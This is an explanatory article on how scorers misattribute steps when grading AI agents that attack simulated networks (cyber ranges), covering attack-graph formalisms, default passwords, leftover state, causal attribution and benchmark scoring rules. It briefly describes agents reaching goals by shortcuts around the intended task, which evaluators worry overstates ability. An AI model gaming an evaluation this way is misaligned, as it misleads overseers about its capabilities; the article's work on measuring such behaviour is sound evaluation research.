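# Misattribution Errors in Scoring AI Agents' Routes Through Attack Graphs

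## Attack graphs, cyber ranges and how agents get credit

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups measure how well AI agents can hack by letting them attack simulated computer networks. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps without a person directing each one. Evaluators often know at least one route through the network in advance, and they score a run by how many of that route's steps the agent took. Misattribution is a scoring error in which the scorer, which may be a program, a language model or a person, credits the agent with a step that did not give it its new access. The access may instead have come from a default password or a session that an earlier run left open. The agent does have the access, but the scorer's account of how it got there is wrong, and so is any score that depends on that account.

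### States, actions and paths

An attack graph shows the possible steps of an attack. The nodes are states an attacker can reach ("has an ordinary account on the web server"), and the edges are the actions that lead from one state to another. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study of language-model agents that attack networks of many machines, defines the graph as G = (S, A, S_o, S_g). S is the set of states, S_o the starting states and S_g the goal states. A is the set of actions, each an ordered pair of the state it leaves and the state it reaches. A successful path is a sequence of states that includes every goal state, so an attacker whose goals are three databases must reach all three.

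Commands are the level below actions. In the same formalism, a command takes a host, a name and some parameters and returns an output. One action usually takes several commands, and nothing in a command marks which action it belongs to, so somebody has to assign each command to an action.

Because an action is only a pair of states, two techniques that share a start state and an end state count as one action. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent became administrator through a software flaw or a badly set file permission has to give each technique its own labeled edge between the same two nodes.

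Red teams, the groups that attack a network to test it, drew the early attack graphs by hand. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, replaced the drawing with model checking, which automatically searches a formal model for every way to violate a stated property, in this case that the intruder never reaches the goal. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, could then guarantee that each path in a graph is a true attack and that no attack is missing. The guarantee covers only the model of the network, so if the model lacks a password that works on the actual machine, the graph lacks it too.

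A reference graph is the attack graph that evaluators treat as the correct account of a test network. Singer and colleagues made one by hand for each of their networks, and report that most of these networks have only one successful attack path.

### Cyber ranges and agent logs

The test networks are called cyber ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes them as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems, in which an agent works alone towards an objective such as finding a protected piece of data. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with 4 subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The builders of these ranges arrange the weaknesses into chains, so the design more or less provides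 the reference graph.

Other ranges are generated by a program. Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 networks with 22 to 50 hosts each, and generated 30 of them automatically. Their program lays out the subnets and hosts, picks the goals, traces attack paths from the attacker's machine to each goal, and then assigns a vulnerability or a misconfiguration to every edge. A verifier confirms that a valid path leads to each goal. This is a sensible check that the intended route works, but it doesn't show that no other route does, which is much harder.

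After a run, the evaluator has a log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs (the instructions, tools and system prompt), execution (the model's reasoning, its tool calls, and the results and errors that came back) and outputs (the final submission and the grader's decision). The execution part matters most for a hacking run, because it shows which command the agent ran, on which host and when, and what the host returned. Singer and colleagues also logged the attack-graph states that each trial reached.

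Such logs are long. The runs in *PentestJudge* (2025), which used a language model to grade trial attacks requirement by requirement, averaged 138 tool calls. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

Agent logs are also one-sided, because they record only what the agent typed and what it got back. If a scheduled job changed a permission on some host, or a second agent logged in there, the log has no trace of it unless the agent happened to look. Evidence of such events would be in the range's own records, if anyone kept them, and the evaluator needs reliable timestamps in both to line them up.

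### Why evaluators credit steps

The simplest score, success or failure, discards a lot of information. The strongest earlier system that Singer and colleagues tested captured a critical asset in only 3 of the 40 networks, but that result doesn't show what went wrong in the other 37. So they looked at the individual tasks in a smaller set of networks. The system had completed between 1 and 30 per cent of the tasks, depending on the network and the model behind it. Between 47 and 90 per cent of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, and it attempted some relevant tasks with the wrong commands. These details are much more useful to a developer trying to improve the system than the number of networks in which it succeeded.

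Testing the skills one at a time does not fill the gap either. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Irregular therefore built the benchmark around whole scenarios, with attack trees (close relatives of attack graphs) that encode what each step depends on.

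Partial credit is now a common way to report results for the strongest models. AISI plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) used in the run. Most lines average ten runs, and the plot marks named milestones. On this measure GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that one cannot tell from the curve alone whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or cannot keep a long plan going.

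AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports complete solves alongside the averages. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A scorer can count complete solves by checking only the end of each run, but averaging steps means judging every step of every run, including runs that took routes the builders did not expect.

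This will probably happen more often as models improve. Zero Energy, the hardest range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no deliberately planted route, and so no ready-made list of steps to count. Both models solved it in every completed run, along paths the builders had not placed there, and AISI reports the result as complete solves.

### Reaching a state and taking an edge

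Suppose a small range has a web server and, behind it, a database server. The reference graph has three edges. In the first, the agent exploits a flaw in the web application to get an ordinary account on the web server. In the second, it raises its privileges to administrator. In the third, it uses those privileges to open a protected file, finds a stored password, and logs in to the database with it.

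Now suppose an agent gets the ordinary account as planned, then logs in to the database server with the default password. A scorer that looks at the final state finds that the agent has reached the database. The only route to the database in the reference graph goes through the administrator account, so the scorer credits the agent with all three edges on that route. The agent took only the first of them, then reached the database by a fourth edge that is not in the graph.

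The database login is state evidence, which shows where the agent got to. Edge evidence would show which action took it there. When the range offers more than one way into a state, state evidence alone may not identify the action. Inferred credit is credit that a scorer gives for a step because the agent reached a later state, without direct evidence of the step. The route that works in the range but is missing from the reference graph is an unmodelled edge.

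Inferred credit is sometimes justified. Agents bundle many actions into one script and outputs get cut off, so requiring direct proof of every step would miss some that the agent took. The inference is sound if only one edge leads into the state and the state did not already hold when the run began. But both conditions must be true of the range as it runs. A reference graph with a single path can make the inference look safe when the evaluator has missed other paths.

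Sheyner and Wing define an action by what must hold before it and what holds after it. A scorer that checks only the later state tests half of that definition. Checking both is better but still doesn't prove that the exploit gave the agent its access, because an agent can meet the preconditions, run the exploit, and gain the access for an unrelated reason. A formal model specifies which action causes each change of state, but in a running network the evaluator has to determine this.

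*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a system that stores each tool's raw output in a file outside the graph. The graph points to the file with a cryptographic fingerprint, so anyone who doubts a finding can open the file and confirm that nobody has altered it. The file proves what the tool printed, but not that the step named on the edge produced that output.

### Four sources of error

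Unintended default credentials are factory-set or widely known passwords that the builders left in place without intending them as a route. In the database server example above, the agent logs in with the manufacturer's password, but the scorer credits it with searching for a stored one.

Residual state is anything left in the range from before the run started, such as files, accounts, sessions or settings. For example, if one agent creates an administrator account and nobody resets the machine, the scorer may credit the next agent with raising its privileges when it only used that account. This is plausible, since RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model took advantage of progress a different model had already made.

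A range is misconfigured when its network differs from its design. In Zero Energy, a router fault let a model reach protected internal services without first compromising the external hosts, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A scorer that inferred from a connection to those services that the model had compromised the external hosts would have been wrong.

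Concurrent processes are anything other than the agent that changes the range during the run, such as a defender, a scheduled job or a second agent. For example, if an exploit fails but a maintenance script then loosens the permissions on the same file, the scorer can wrongly credit the exploit. In Sheyner and Wing's general account of network attacks, a change of state can come from the intruder, the administrator or routine network activity. They leave routine activity out of their worked model to keep it simple, and a reference graph that contains only attacker actions also omits it.

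These faults affect different parts of the formalism. A default password or a misconfigured router adds edges that are missing from A. Residual state makes S_o wrong, because the run does not begin in the state the graph specifies. With concurrent processes, the graph can accurately represent what an attacker could do, but the scorer still makes errors by attributing another process's actions to the attacker. A better graph therefore helps with passwords and routers but does little to prevent errors caused by a stray maintenance script.

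### Two problems that look similar

After an exploit, the evaluator may not know whether the agent gained anything, because the tool's output is ambiguous or the only sign of success is the agent's own claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the final state resolves this kind of doubt, but it does not help with misattribution, where the final state is not in dispute.

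The other problem is a valid alternative route that the evaluator wrongly treats as cheating. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. Kirgis and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an agent gets the right result by a shortcut around the intended task and the score overstates its ability. Either worry could apply to an agent that gets in with a factory password, depending on what the evaluator set out to measure. Trying default passwords is ordinary attacker behaviour, and the agent has broken in, but it has not shown that it can exploit the flaw in the reference graph. Two scorers can agree about which edge the agent took and still disagree about whether it should count, but only a mistake about the edge is misattribution.

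### Coverage and path optimality

Coverage is the share of the reference graph's edges that the scorer credits to one run or to a set of runs combined. It measures how much of the known attack surface the agents exercised, so it leaves out attacks that are missing from the graph. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of annotated vulnerabilities that appear in automatically generated attack paths, and reports a mean of 53.7 per cent over 54 tasks. It classes 83.9 per cent of the generated paths as noise, meaning that they are irrelevant to the annotations. The paper warns that restricting the generator to the annotations could keep agents from finding other attacks that succeed.

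Path optimality is the length of the shortest path in the reference graph divided by the length of the path the scorer credits to the agent. A value of 1 means the credited route was as short as the graph allows, and detours lower the value towards zero.

Some scores don't depend on which edges the agent is credited with. Singer and colleagues also measure the fraction of a network's critical assets that a system captures across its trials, which a scorer can calculate without deciding how the agent reached them. Coverage and path optimality, however, both start from a list of credited edges. Neither definition allows for unmodelled edges, so when an agent takes one, the scorer must leave it out, substitute a modelled edge, or redraw the graph.

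## How one wrongly credited step changes path and coverage scores

A small example shows what one misattribution does to the numbers. The network and all the runs in it are invented. It has a web server, a file server, a backup host and a database, and its reference graph has six edges:

- e1: from outside to an ordinary account on the web server
- e2: from that account to root, the administrator account, on the web server
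- e3: from root on the web server to the database
- e4: from the ordinary account on the web server to the file server
- e5: from the file server to the backup host
- e6: from the backup host to the database

Every attack begins with e1. The agent can then go through root (e1, e2, e3), which takes three steps in total, or through the file server and the backup host (e1, e4, e5, e6), which takes four. The short route earns a coverage of 3/6 and a path optimality of 3/3, or 1.00. The long route earns a coverage of 4/6 and a path optimality of 3/4, or 0.75.

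The longer route necessarily has better coverage and worse optimality. If the scorer credits one complete path of k edges with no repeats, coverage is k/6 and optimality is 3/k, so their product is always 3/6. For a single successful run, both scores depend only on the length of the credited path, so an error in that length makes both wrong.

### A forgotten factory password

Suppose the builders forgot to change the factory password on the database. The agent takes e1, then uses that password to log in to the database from the web server. This login is an unmodelled edge from the ordinary web account straight to the database.

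A scorer that fills in the shortest path credits e1, e2 and e3, for a coverage of 3/6 and a path optimality of 1.00. Another scorer might take into account that the agent used a password and no exploit. If the file server route is the one with planted passwords, that scorer may credit e1, e4, e5 and e6 instead, for a coverage of 4/6 and an optimality of 0.75. A strict scorer credits only edges with direct evidence, which here means e1 alone. Coverage is then 1/6, and path optimality is undefined because there is no complete path. If the evaluator records the undefined value as zero, the agent that broke in fastest gets the lowest possible optimality score.

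The obvious repair is to add the login to the graph as a seventh edge, e7. The shortest path is now two edges long and the agent took both, so optimality is 2/2, or 1.00. Coverage is 2/7 if the evaluator credits e7, or 1/7 if the evaluator counts e7 in the total but gives no credit for it because nobody meant to test it.

The repair also changes other agents' scores. An agent that used exploits to traverse e1, e2 and e3 had an optimality of 1.00 on the old graph but has 2/3, or 0.67, on the new one, although its run is the same. An evaluator who discovers a shortcut halfway through a study therefore has to rescore the earlier runs.

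An optimality score above 1 is an easy-to-check warning sign of missing edges, because it is impossible when the graph is complete. If the scorer keeps the old graph but counts the steps the agent really took, optimality is 3/2, or 1.50. Inferred credit hides this sign because it replaces the agent's path with one from the graph.

### A root account from an earlier run

In another run the agent takes e1, finds a root account that an earlier run created, logs in to it, and takes e3. The ordinary account, root and the database appear in the expected order, so the scorer credits the agent with 3/6 instead of the 2/6 it earned.

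Path optimality doesn't reveal the error, because the credited path has three edges and scores 1.00. The formal graph can't reveal it either, because logging in to the leftover account connects the same two states as e2.

Before each run, the evaluator has to reset the network, or at least list the root accounts. Adding an edge would be wrong here because the leftover account exists only in runs after the one that created it.

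When runs are pooled, the effect on coverage depends on who created the account. If the same agent created it in its first run and used it in its second, its pooled coverage correctly includes e2, and only the second run's score is wrong. If a different model created the account, e2 doesn't belong in the total for the model that used it.

### A blocked route

Now suppose a firewall fault blocks the connection that e3 needs, so the graph has an edge that the range lacks. The agent takes e1, e4, e5 and e6, which is the best route available. The scorer divides the three edges of the graph's shortest route by the four taken and reports 0.75. The score should be 1.00, because the shortest working route has four edges. An agent that first takes e2, finds the way blocked and turns back takes five edges in total, for an optimality of 0.60 on the faulty graph and 0.80 on a corrected one.

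The error here is in the standard of comparison. It isn't strictly misattribution, because the agent took every edge that the scorer credited. A scorer that detects the database access and fills in the shortest path would report the correct score of 1.00, but for a route that no agent could have used. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the scorer credited the right steps.

| Run | Scoring | Credited edges | Coverage | Path optimality |
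|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory password | Shortest path inferred | e1, e2, e3 | 3/6 | 1.00 |
| Factory password | Password-like route inferred | e1, e4, e5, e6 | 4/6 | 0.75 |
| Factory password | Strict | e1 | 1/6 | none |
| Factory password | e7 added and credited | e1, e7 | 2/7 | 1.00 |
| Leftover root account | Inferred | e1, e2, e3 | 3/6 | 1.00 |
| Leftover root account | Strict | e1, e3 | 2/6 | none |
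| Blocked e3 | Original graph | e1, e4, e5, e6 | 4/6 | 0.75 |
| Blocked e3 | e3 removed | e1, e4, e5, e6 | 4/5 | 1.00 |

One wrong edge changes coverage by 17 percentage points in a graph this small. The effect is much smaller in a large graph. The replica of the Equifax network that Singer and colleagues built takes 246 tasks to complete, so a single wrong credit would change the share of completed tasks by 0.4 points. But when inferred credit is wrong, it is rarely wrong for only one edge. If an agent takes a shortcut past twenty steps, inference wrongly credits it with all twenty. Something similar can happen on a smaller scale wherever evaluators track milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into 9 milestones, and anyone who converts a milestone back into steps has to infer the ones in between.

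### Ten runs

Averaging over many runs doesn't remove these errors, because the same password is there every time. Pooled coverage, which counts an edge if any run is credited with it, makes the errors larger. Suppose an agent never takes e2, but the scorer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly crediting it in each run. The chance that e2 appears in the pooled coverage of ten runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

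Success rates for a single skill have a different problem, because some runs never attempt the skill. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how good an agent is at e2, raising its privileges to root. In four of ten runs, the agent reaches the database through the password shortcut without trying e2. In the other six it tries e2, and in three of those it succeeds and goes on to the database. Inferred credit counts e2 as a success in all seven runs that reached the database, a rate of 70 per cent. Strict scoring counts three successes in ten runs, or 30 per cent. The success rate per attempt is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent.

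The last figure may be the fair one, but the agent chose when to try e2, so the six attempts are not a random sample. If it tried e2 only when it had already spotted an obvious flaw, 50 per cent is too high. If it tried e2 only in its more careless runs, when it overlooked the password, it might have done better in the other four, and 50 per cent is too low. Had it been forced to try e2 in those four runs, its overall success rate could have been anywhere from 30 per cent, the strict score, to 70 per cent, the score with inferred credit. The rate per attempt is a good estimate only if the agent would have succeeded about as often in those runs as in the six observed ones. Six attempts are also so few that, even without any selection, a 95 per cent confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 19 to 81 per cent.

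Selection matters most in comparisons between models, since a stronger agent will probably find more shortcuts. Call the agent above A and add two more:

| Agent | Runs by shortcut | Runs that try e2 | Successes at e2 | Inferred | Strict | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

B has never failed at e2, yet strict scoring ranks it below A because B usually didn't need root. Inferred credit ranks C above A at a skill C has never shown. Each rule gets one of the two comparisons backwards. A statistical correction for the scorer's error rate can bring the count of real successes back to the strict figure, but it can't replace the missing data from runs where B didn't attempt e2.

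### The but-for test

Crediting e2 means claiming that the agent gained root because it raised its privileges. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a claim about actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what causes such events in general. The usual starting point is the but-for test from law. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes A as a cause of B under this test if B would not have happened had A not happened.

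The test works in the easy cases. The agent with the factory password never took e2, so e2 can't have caused anything. If an agent runs an exploit that fails and then logs in to a leftover root account, the exploit earns no credit because the agent would have had root without it.

However, the but-for test can give the wrong result on ordinary runs. Suppose an agent takes e1, e2 and e3 as the builders planned. If e2 had failed, a capable agent would have reached the database through the file server instead, so e2 is not a but-for cause of its success. The better an agent is at finding another route, the fewer of its steps pass the test, which is clearly undesirable for scoring.

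Halpern discusses a railway example with the same structure. An engineer flips a switch, the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Whether flipping the switch is a cause of the train's arrival depends on how finely the model describes the train's route. It is not a cause if the model has one variable each for the switch, the track and the arrival, but it is a cause if the model has separate variables for "went on the left track" and "went on the right track".

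In practice, a scorer can ask what caused the next state rather than the final one. The alternative route through the file server doesn't lead to root, so e2 is a but-for cause of the agent having root, provided that no leftover account was available. The scorer then asks separately what opened the database. This fits coverage scoring, which counts edges, each with its own end state.

### When two routes lead to the same access

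Asking edge by edge doesn't help if two routes lead into the same state. The literature distinguishes two situations.

In overdetermination, two sufficient causes both operate. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses the standard example of a forest fire with both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either had been absent, the other would still have burned the forest down, so the but-for test identifies neither as a cause. In the six-edge network, suppose the database password sits in a protected file on the web server. The agent gains root access by e2, and meanwhile a maintenance script makes the file readable by everyone. When the agent opens the file, either its root privileges or the loosened permissions alone would have been enough.

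In preemption, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one did and prevented the other from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) separates early from late preemption. In an example of early preemption, one of two assassins lowers his gun when he sees the other fire. An agent does the same when it drops its plan to get root because the factory password worked. In late preemption, both processes are under way. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. An agent can produce late preemption by running two scripts at once, one that tries passwords and one that works through e2 and e3. If the password script opens the database first, the other script finds a session already open and stops.

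The most widely used solution comes from Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Halpern's 2015 version, X is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change X, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

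If the set in the second condition is empty, the definition is the but-for test. Otherwise, it allows us to hold part of what happened fixed and then imagine a change.

We can model the two scripts with five yes-or-no variables. P is 1 if the agent tries the password, and R is 1 if it launches the route through root. PH is 1 if the password opens the database, RH is 1 if the root route does, and D is 1 if the agent has database access. The equations are PH = P, RH = (R and not PH), and D = (PH or RH). In the actual run, P, R, PH and D are 1 and RH is 0. Changing P to 0 makes PH 0 and RH 1, so the agent still gets in and the password fails the but-for test. But if we hold RH at its actual value of 0 and change P to 0, D becomes 0, so the password was a cause. Changing R to 0 leaves D at 1 whatever we hold fixed, so the root route was not a cause. The agent should therefore get no credit for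 e3, but it should get credit for e2 if the script had reached root before it stopped.

This analysis needs PH and RH. With only P, R and D, the two routes are symmetrical, and a scorer with only state evidence has just D. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that, in general, a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause. In a murder trial with two gunmen, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. In a cyber range, it would be the account name, source host and time of the login that opened the database.

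The theories differ on overdetermination. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, the lightning and the match are each a cause of the fire. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone, and the two together are one cause with two parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis thought such cases make poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) makes the label depend on the theory. An outcome is overdetermined if, under the theory, it has a cause that fails the but-for test. So when root privileges and loosened permissions would each have been enough to open the file, there may be no fact for the scorer to find. The evaluator can credit e3, for a coverage of 3/6, or withhold credit, for 2/6, but should fix the rule in advance.

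Describing the outcome in more detail makes the but-for test work again. The agent would have reached the database anyway, but it would not have opened that particular session, at that minute, from that account. Lewis rejected this approach as a general policy because it produces too many causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, then dinner becomes a cause of the death. Similarly, a port scan that delayed the login by a minute would become a cause of the access. It seems safe to include the account and the host in the outcome, but not the exact time.

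### Changing a step and running the agent again

In principle, an evaluator can apply the but-for test by experiment. Researchers already do something like this to find out why agents fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. When several errors meet this condition, the paper picks the earliest, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does the same. Picking the earliest is reasonable for debugging but would be useless for scoring a successful attack. Everything in the six-edge network depends on e1, so the earliest decisive step is e1 in every run.

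*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restarts a run from a chosen step, has the same model decide that step again, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times to see how often the outcome changes. If an agent got in with the factory password, it would try the password again in some replays, and in others it would go for root and succeed. The measured effect of the password would then be small. This correctly reflects how much the agent depended on the password, but the scorer wanted to know which edge it took. The method would also be hard to apply in a cyber range, where the evaluator would have to restore every host to its exact earlier state before each replay. Shah used simulated tools and left tools with real side effects out of scope.

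Testing steps one at a time also miscounts steps that work together. In Shah's example, a failure needs two bad steps. If each test leaves the other bad step in place, both look fully responsible and their effects add up to about 2. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step adds over all the orders in which the steps could join. In a simulated case with a known answer, it gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, which together are close to the true total of 0.91. For two routes that would each have been enough, the rule gives each one half. This is a defensible way to share credit under overdetermination (coverage in the example with the loosened permissions would be 2.5/6). But if the only outcome measured is whether the agent got in, the rule also gives each route one half under preemption, even though the agent got in through only one of them.

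In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) built a four-step chain in which one step retrieves a value, a later tool call usually acts on it, and the other two steps do nothing. When the replay makes a fresh random choice at every later step, one of the idle steps gets exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval. Reusing the original random choices reduces the idle steps' measured effect to zero. But in about one run in ten the retrieval also measures zero, because its direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel out, so a zero does not show that a step did nothing.

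Mahale also compared two rules for identifying the responsible step. Under Shah's rule, it is the last point at which a new decision could still change the outcome, which was the tool call in all 60 trials. Under the other rule, it is the step with the largest effect of its own, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale regards both answers as defensible because the rules address different questions. An attack has the same structure when an agent finds a stored password and then logs in with it. Anyone who scores these as two edges needs to decide beforehand what evidence each requires.

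*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an event under the 2015 definition and is computationally practical for models of up to 15 variables. However, it takes the causal model as given, so even a complete search of the six-edge graph would not find the factory password.

### Giving zero to everything after the first error

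Inferred credit works backwards from a late success to the steps before it, whereas *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty forwards from an invalid step to the steps after it. In this system, language models write attack graphs for vehicles, and another language model grades each graph against a documented attack. The largest part of the grade is worth 60 points. Each step gets 1 if it is valid, 0.5 if it is partly valid and 0 if it is invalid, and the average is multiplied by 60. Once a step is invalid, all later steps also count as zero, which *GARAGE* calls cascade failure.

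An early error can lower a score sharply. GPT-5.2 averaged 83.9 out of 100 on an attack on a BMW but 40.6 on one on a Jeep. In nine of its ten Jeep attempts, it chose the wrong network protocol in the opening steps and so lost credit for the steps that followed. Several of the weaker models had scores in two clusters, one high and one near zero, depending on whether the early steps were right. Pi and colleagues attribute this spread to the scoring rule rather than to erratic models. They also report a second score that credits a correct later step even if an earlier one is missing. All eight models averaged higher on it, by 3.4 to 13.1 points.

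The three rules score the run with the leftover root account differently. Inferred credit counts e1, e2 and e3, for a score of 3/6. Strict scoring counts e1 and e3, for 2/6. The cascade rule stops at e2, because the agent did not earn it, and counts only e1, for 1/6.

The cascade rule makes sense for the graphs Pi and colleagues graded because those graphs are proposals. If the third step of a plan is impossible, nobody following the plan will reach the fourth. In a live range, the agent has already reached it. An "invalid" step in the middle of a successful run usually means that the scorer is wrong about the route, and giving the later steps zero discards steps the agent demonstrably took. The lower score of 1/6 is still useful because it is what this agent would have earned in the worst case without the leftover account, which it may have needed to reach root.

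Missed evidence also affects the rules differently. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step chain without any shortcut, and the scorer has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each step. Strict scoring credits 95 per cent of the steps on average. The cascade rule credits only 48 per cent, because one missed step removes credit for every step after it. Inferred credit loses almost nothing, because any later step the scorer recognises also earns credit for the missed steps before it. This is the best argument for inferred credit, and it holds as long as the range has no shortcuts.

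## How published benchmarks decide that a step was taken

A published scoring procedure is evidence of which mistakes a scorer can make, but not of how often it makes them. Most benchmarks avoid these mistakes by scoring only the end result. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers authorised trial attacks by language models, compares 19 benchmarks and finds that only four give partial credit. One of the four, AutoPenBench, sets milestones for single commands and for whole phases of an attack, and uses a language model to judge which milestones an agent has reached.

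In other studies, people judge the runs. For *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), researchers ran agents against 120 small vulnerable systems and compared each run by hand with the known solution, using eleven milestones. One milestone is obtaining or writing an exploit. Another is successful lateral movement, meaning moving from one compromised host to another. As worded, the second milestone describes a result, so an agent could earn it with an exploit or with a password left there by accident.

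### Scoring human trainees

Instructors had the same problem when scoring human trainees. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises* (Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a trainee who has gained administrator access. The usual dashboard shows that the trainee achieved the goal, but not whether they carried out a perfect attack, got there by trial and error, guessed at random or used traces left by a previous player.

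Their solution is to compare two graphs. The instructor draws a reference graph, and software builds a second graph of what the trainee did from command histories, web browsing, network events and running processes. The software turns these records into a timeline of standard events and compares each event with the reference graph. If an event matches an edge, the software adds that edge and the resulting state to the trainee's graph. If an event matches nothing, the software draws it as an edge to an error node, labelled with the next state the instructor expected. Further wrong actions at the same stage go to the same error node.

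An unintended action that succeeds also goes to the error node at first. The software detects the success only when the trainee reaches the end of the exercise without having followed an intended path. It then removes all the events from the latest error node, sorts them by time, gives each one a new node marked as unintended, and joins these nodes into a path. The graph then includes the trainee's route as a valid solution that the instructor did not foresee.

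This is better than filling in the steps of the intended route, but the software cannot determine which of the unmatched events mattered, so the new path includes failed attempts. In the six-edge network, suppose an agent takes e1, fails with three exploits, and then logs in to the database with the factory password. The reconstructed path has five steps, although two were enough. Dividing the graph's shortest path of three by five gives an optimality of 0.60. The agent's real route would give 1.50, and a value above 1 would reveal the missing edge. Andreolini and colleagues intend these paths to help instructors find alternative solutions and draw better reference graphs, and don't recommend computing scores from them.

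How much the method can misattribute depends on how finely the instructor draws the graph. An edge might be a single command in an introductory exam, or a whole operation that ends in a sub-goal in a red-team exercise. Logging in to a leftover administrator account could match an edge defined as "become administrator", but it doesn't match an edge defined as one particular exploit, so there it goes to the error node. A finer graph lowers this risk of misattribution, but any technique the instructor left out counts as a mistake.

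In 2024 some of the same researchers tested two scores based on these graphs. The first score in Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating Trainees in Large Cyber Exercises*, is essentially path optimality, with zero for anyone who doesn't finish. The second measures how much the two graphs overlap. For edges it is

1 − |E_u Δ E_r| / |E_u ∪ E_r|

where E_u is the set of edges in the trainee's graph, E_r is the set in the reference graph, and Δ picks out the edges that are in only one of them. This is the same as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either graph. The full score averages this figure with the same calculation for nodes.

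The overlap score penalizes shortcuts heavily. In the six-edge network, an agent that takes e1 and then uses the factory password shares one edge with the reference graph. The two graphs have seven distinct edges between them, so the edge overlap is 1/7, or 0.14. An agent that takes e1, e4 and e5 and then stops scores 3/6, or 0.50, without reaching the database.

Artioli and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated trainees in a lab of 50 hosts. An expert reached the goal in one step and got an overlap score of 0.035. A beginner with a 95 per cent error rate took nine steps without reaching the goal and got 0.07. The path-length score ranked them correctly, giving the expert 1 and the beginner 0. They concluded that the overlap score was unusable in labs of about 15 or more hosts, because a trainee could only score highly by exploiting every host in every way the instructor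 had listed.

They then split the lab into one small graph per challenge and a global graph connecting the challenges. On the challenge graphs, the expert now scored 0.95 and the beginner between 0.10 and 0.20, but on the global graph the beginner still scored higher, with 0.07 to the expert's 0.027. Coverage has a similar weakness, as the longer route in the six-edge network showed.

### Keywords in the agent's output

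Singer and colleagues score tasks from the output of the agent's commands. They developed the procedure to find out where ExpertPromptShell, the strongest of the earlier systems they tested, went wrong on MHBench. It has five steps:

1. For each network, they wrote a reference solution by hand. It lists the tasks needed to reach every critical asset and the commands that carry out each task.
2. They stored the output of every command in the solution. A correct vulnerability scan, for example, prints the identifier of a particular known flaw.
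3. They searched the output of the agent's commands for keywords from the stored outputs. If the keywords matched, they counted the task as done.
4. They tagged a task as irrelevant if its command name and host did not appear in any command of the reference solution. They then checked by hand that the tagged commands did not belong to a solution they had overlooked.
5. They checked the remaining commands for correct parameters and syntax.

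Analysing the failed commands took so much manual work that they did it for only two networks, the Equifax replica and a chain of four layers. ExpertPromptShell had done best on these two. The finding that 47 to 90 per cent of its commands were irrelevant therefore comes from 2 of the 40 networks, and the share could be quite different in the rest. The agent implemented 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks incorrectly.

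The fourth step is also ambiguous. It could mean that neither the command name nor the host appears in the solution, or that the two never appear together. Under the first reading, no command the agent runs from the attacker's machine counts as irrelevant if the solution also uses that machine. The second reading would tag many more commands as irrelevant.

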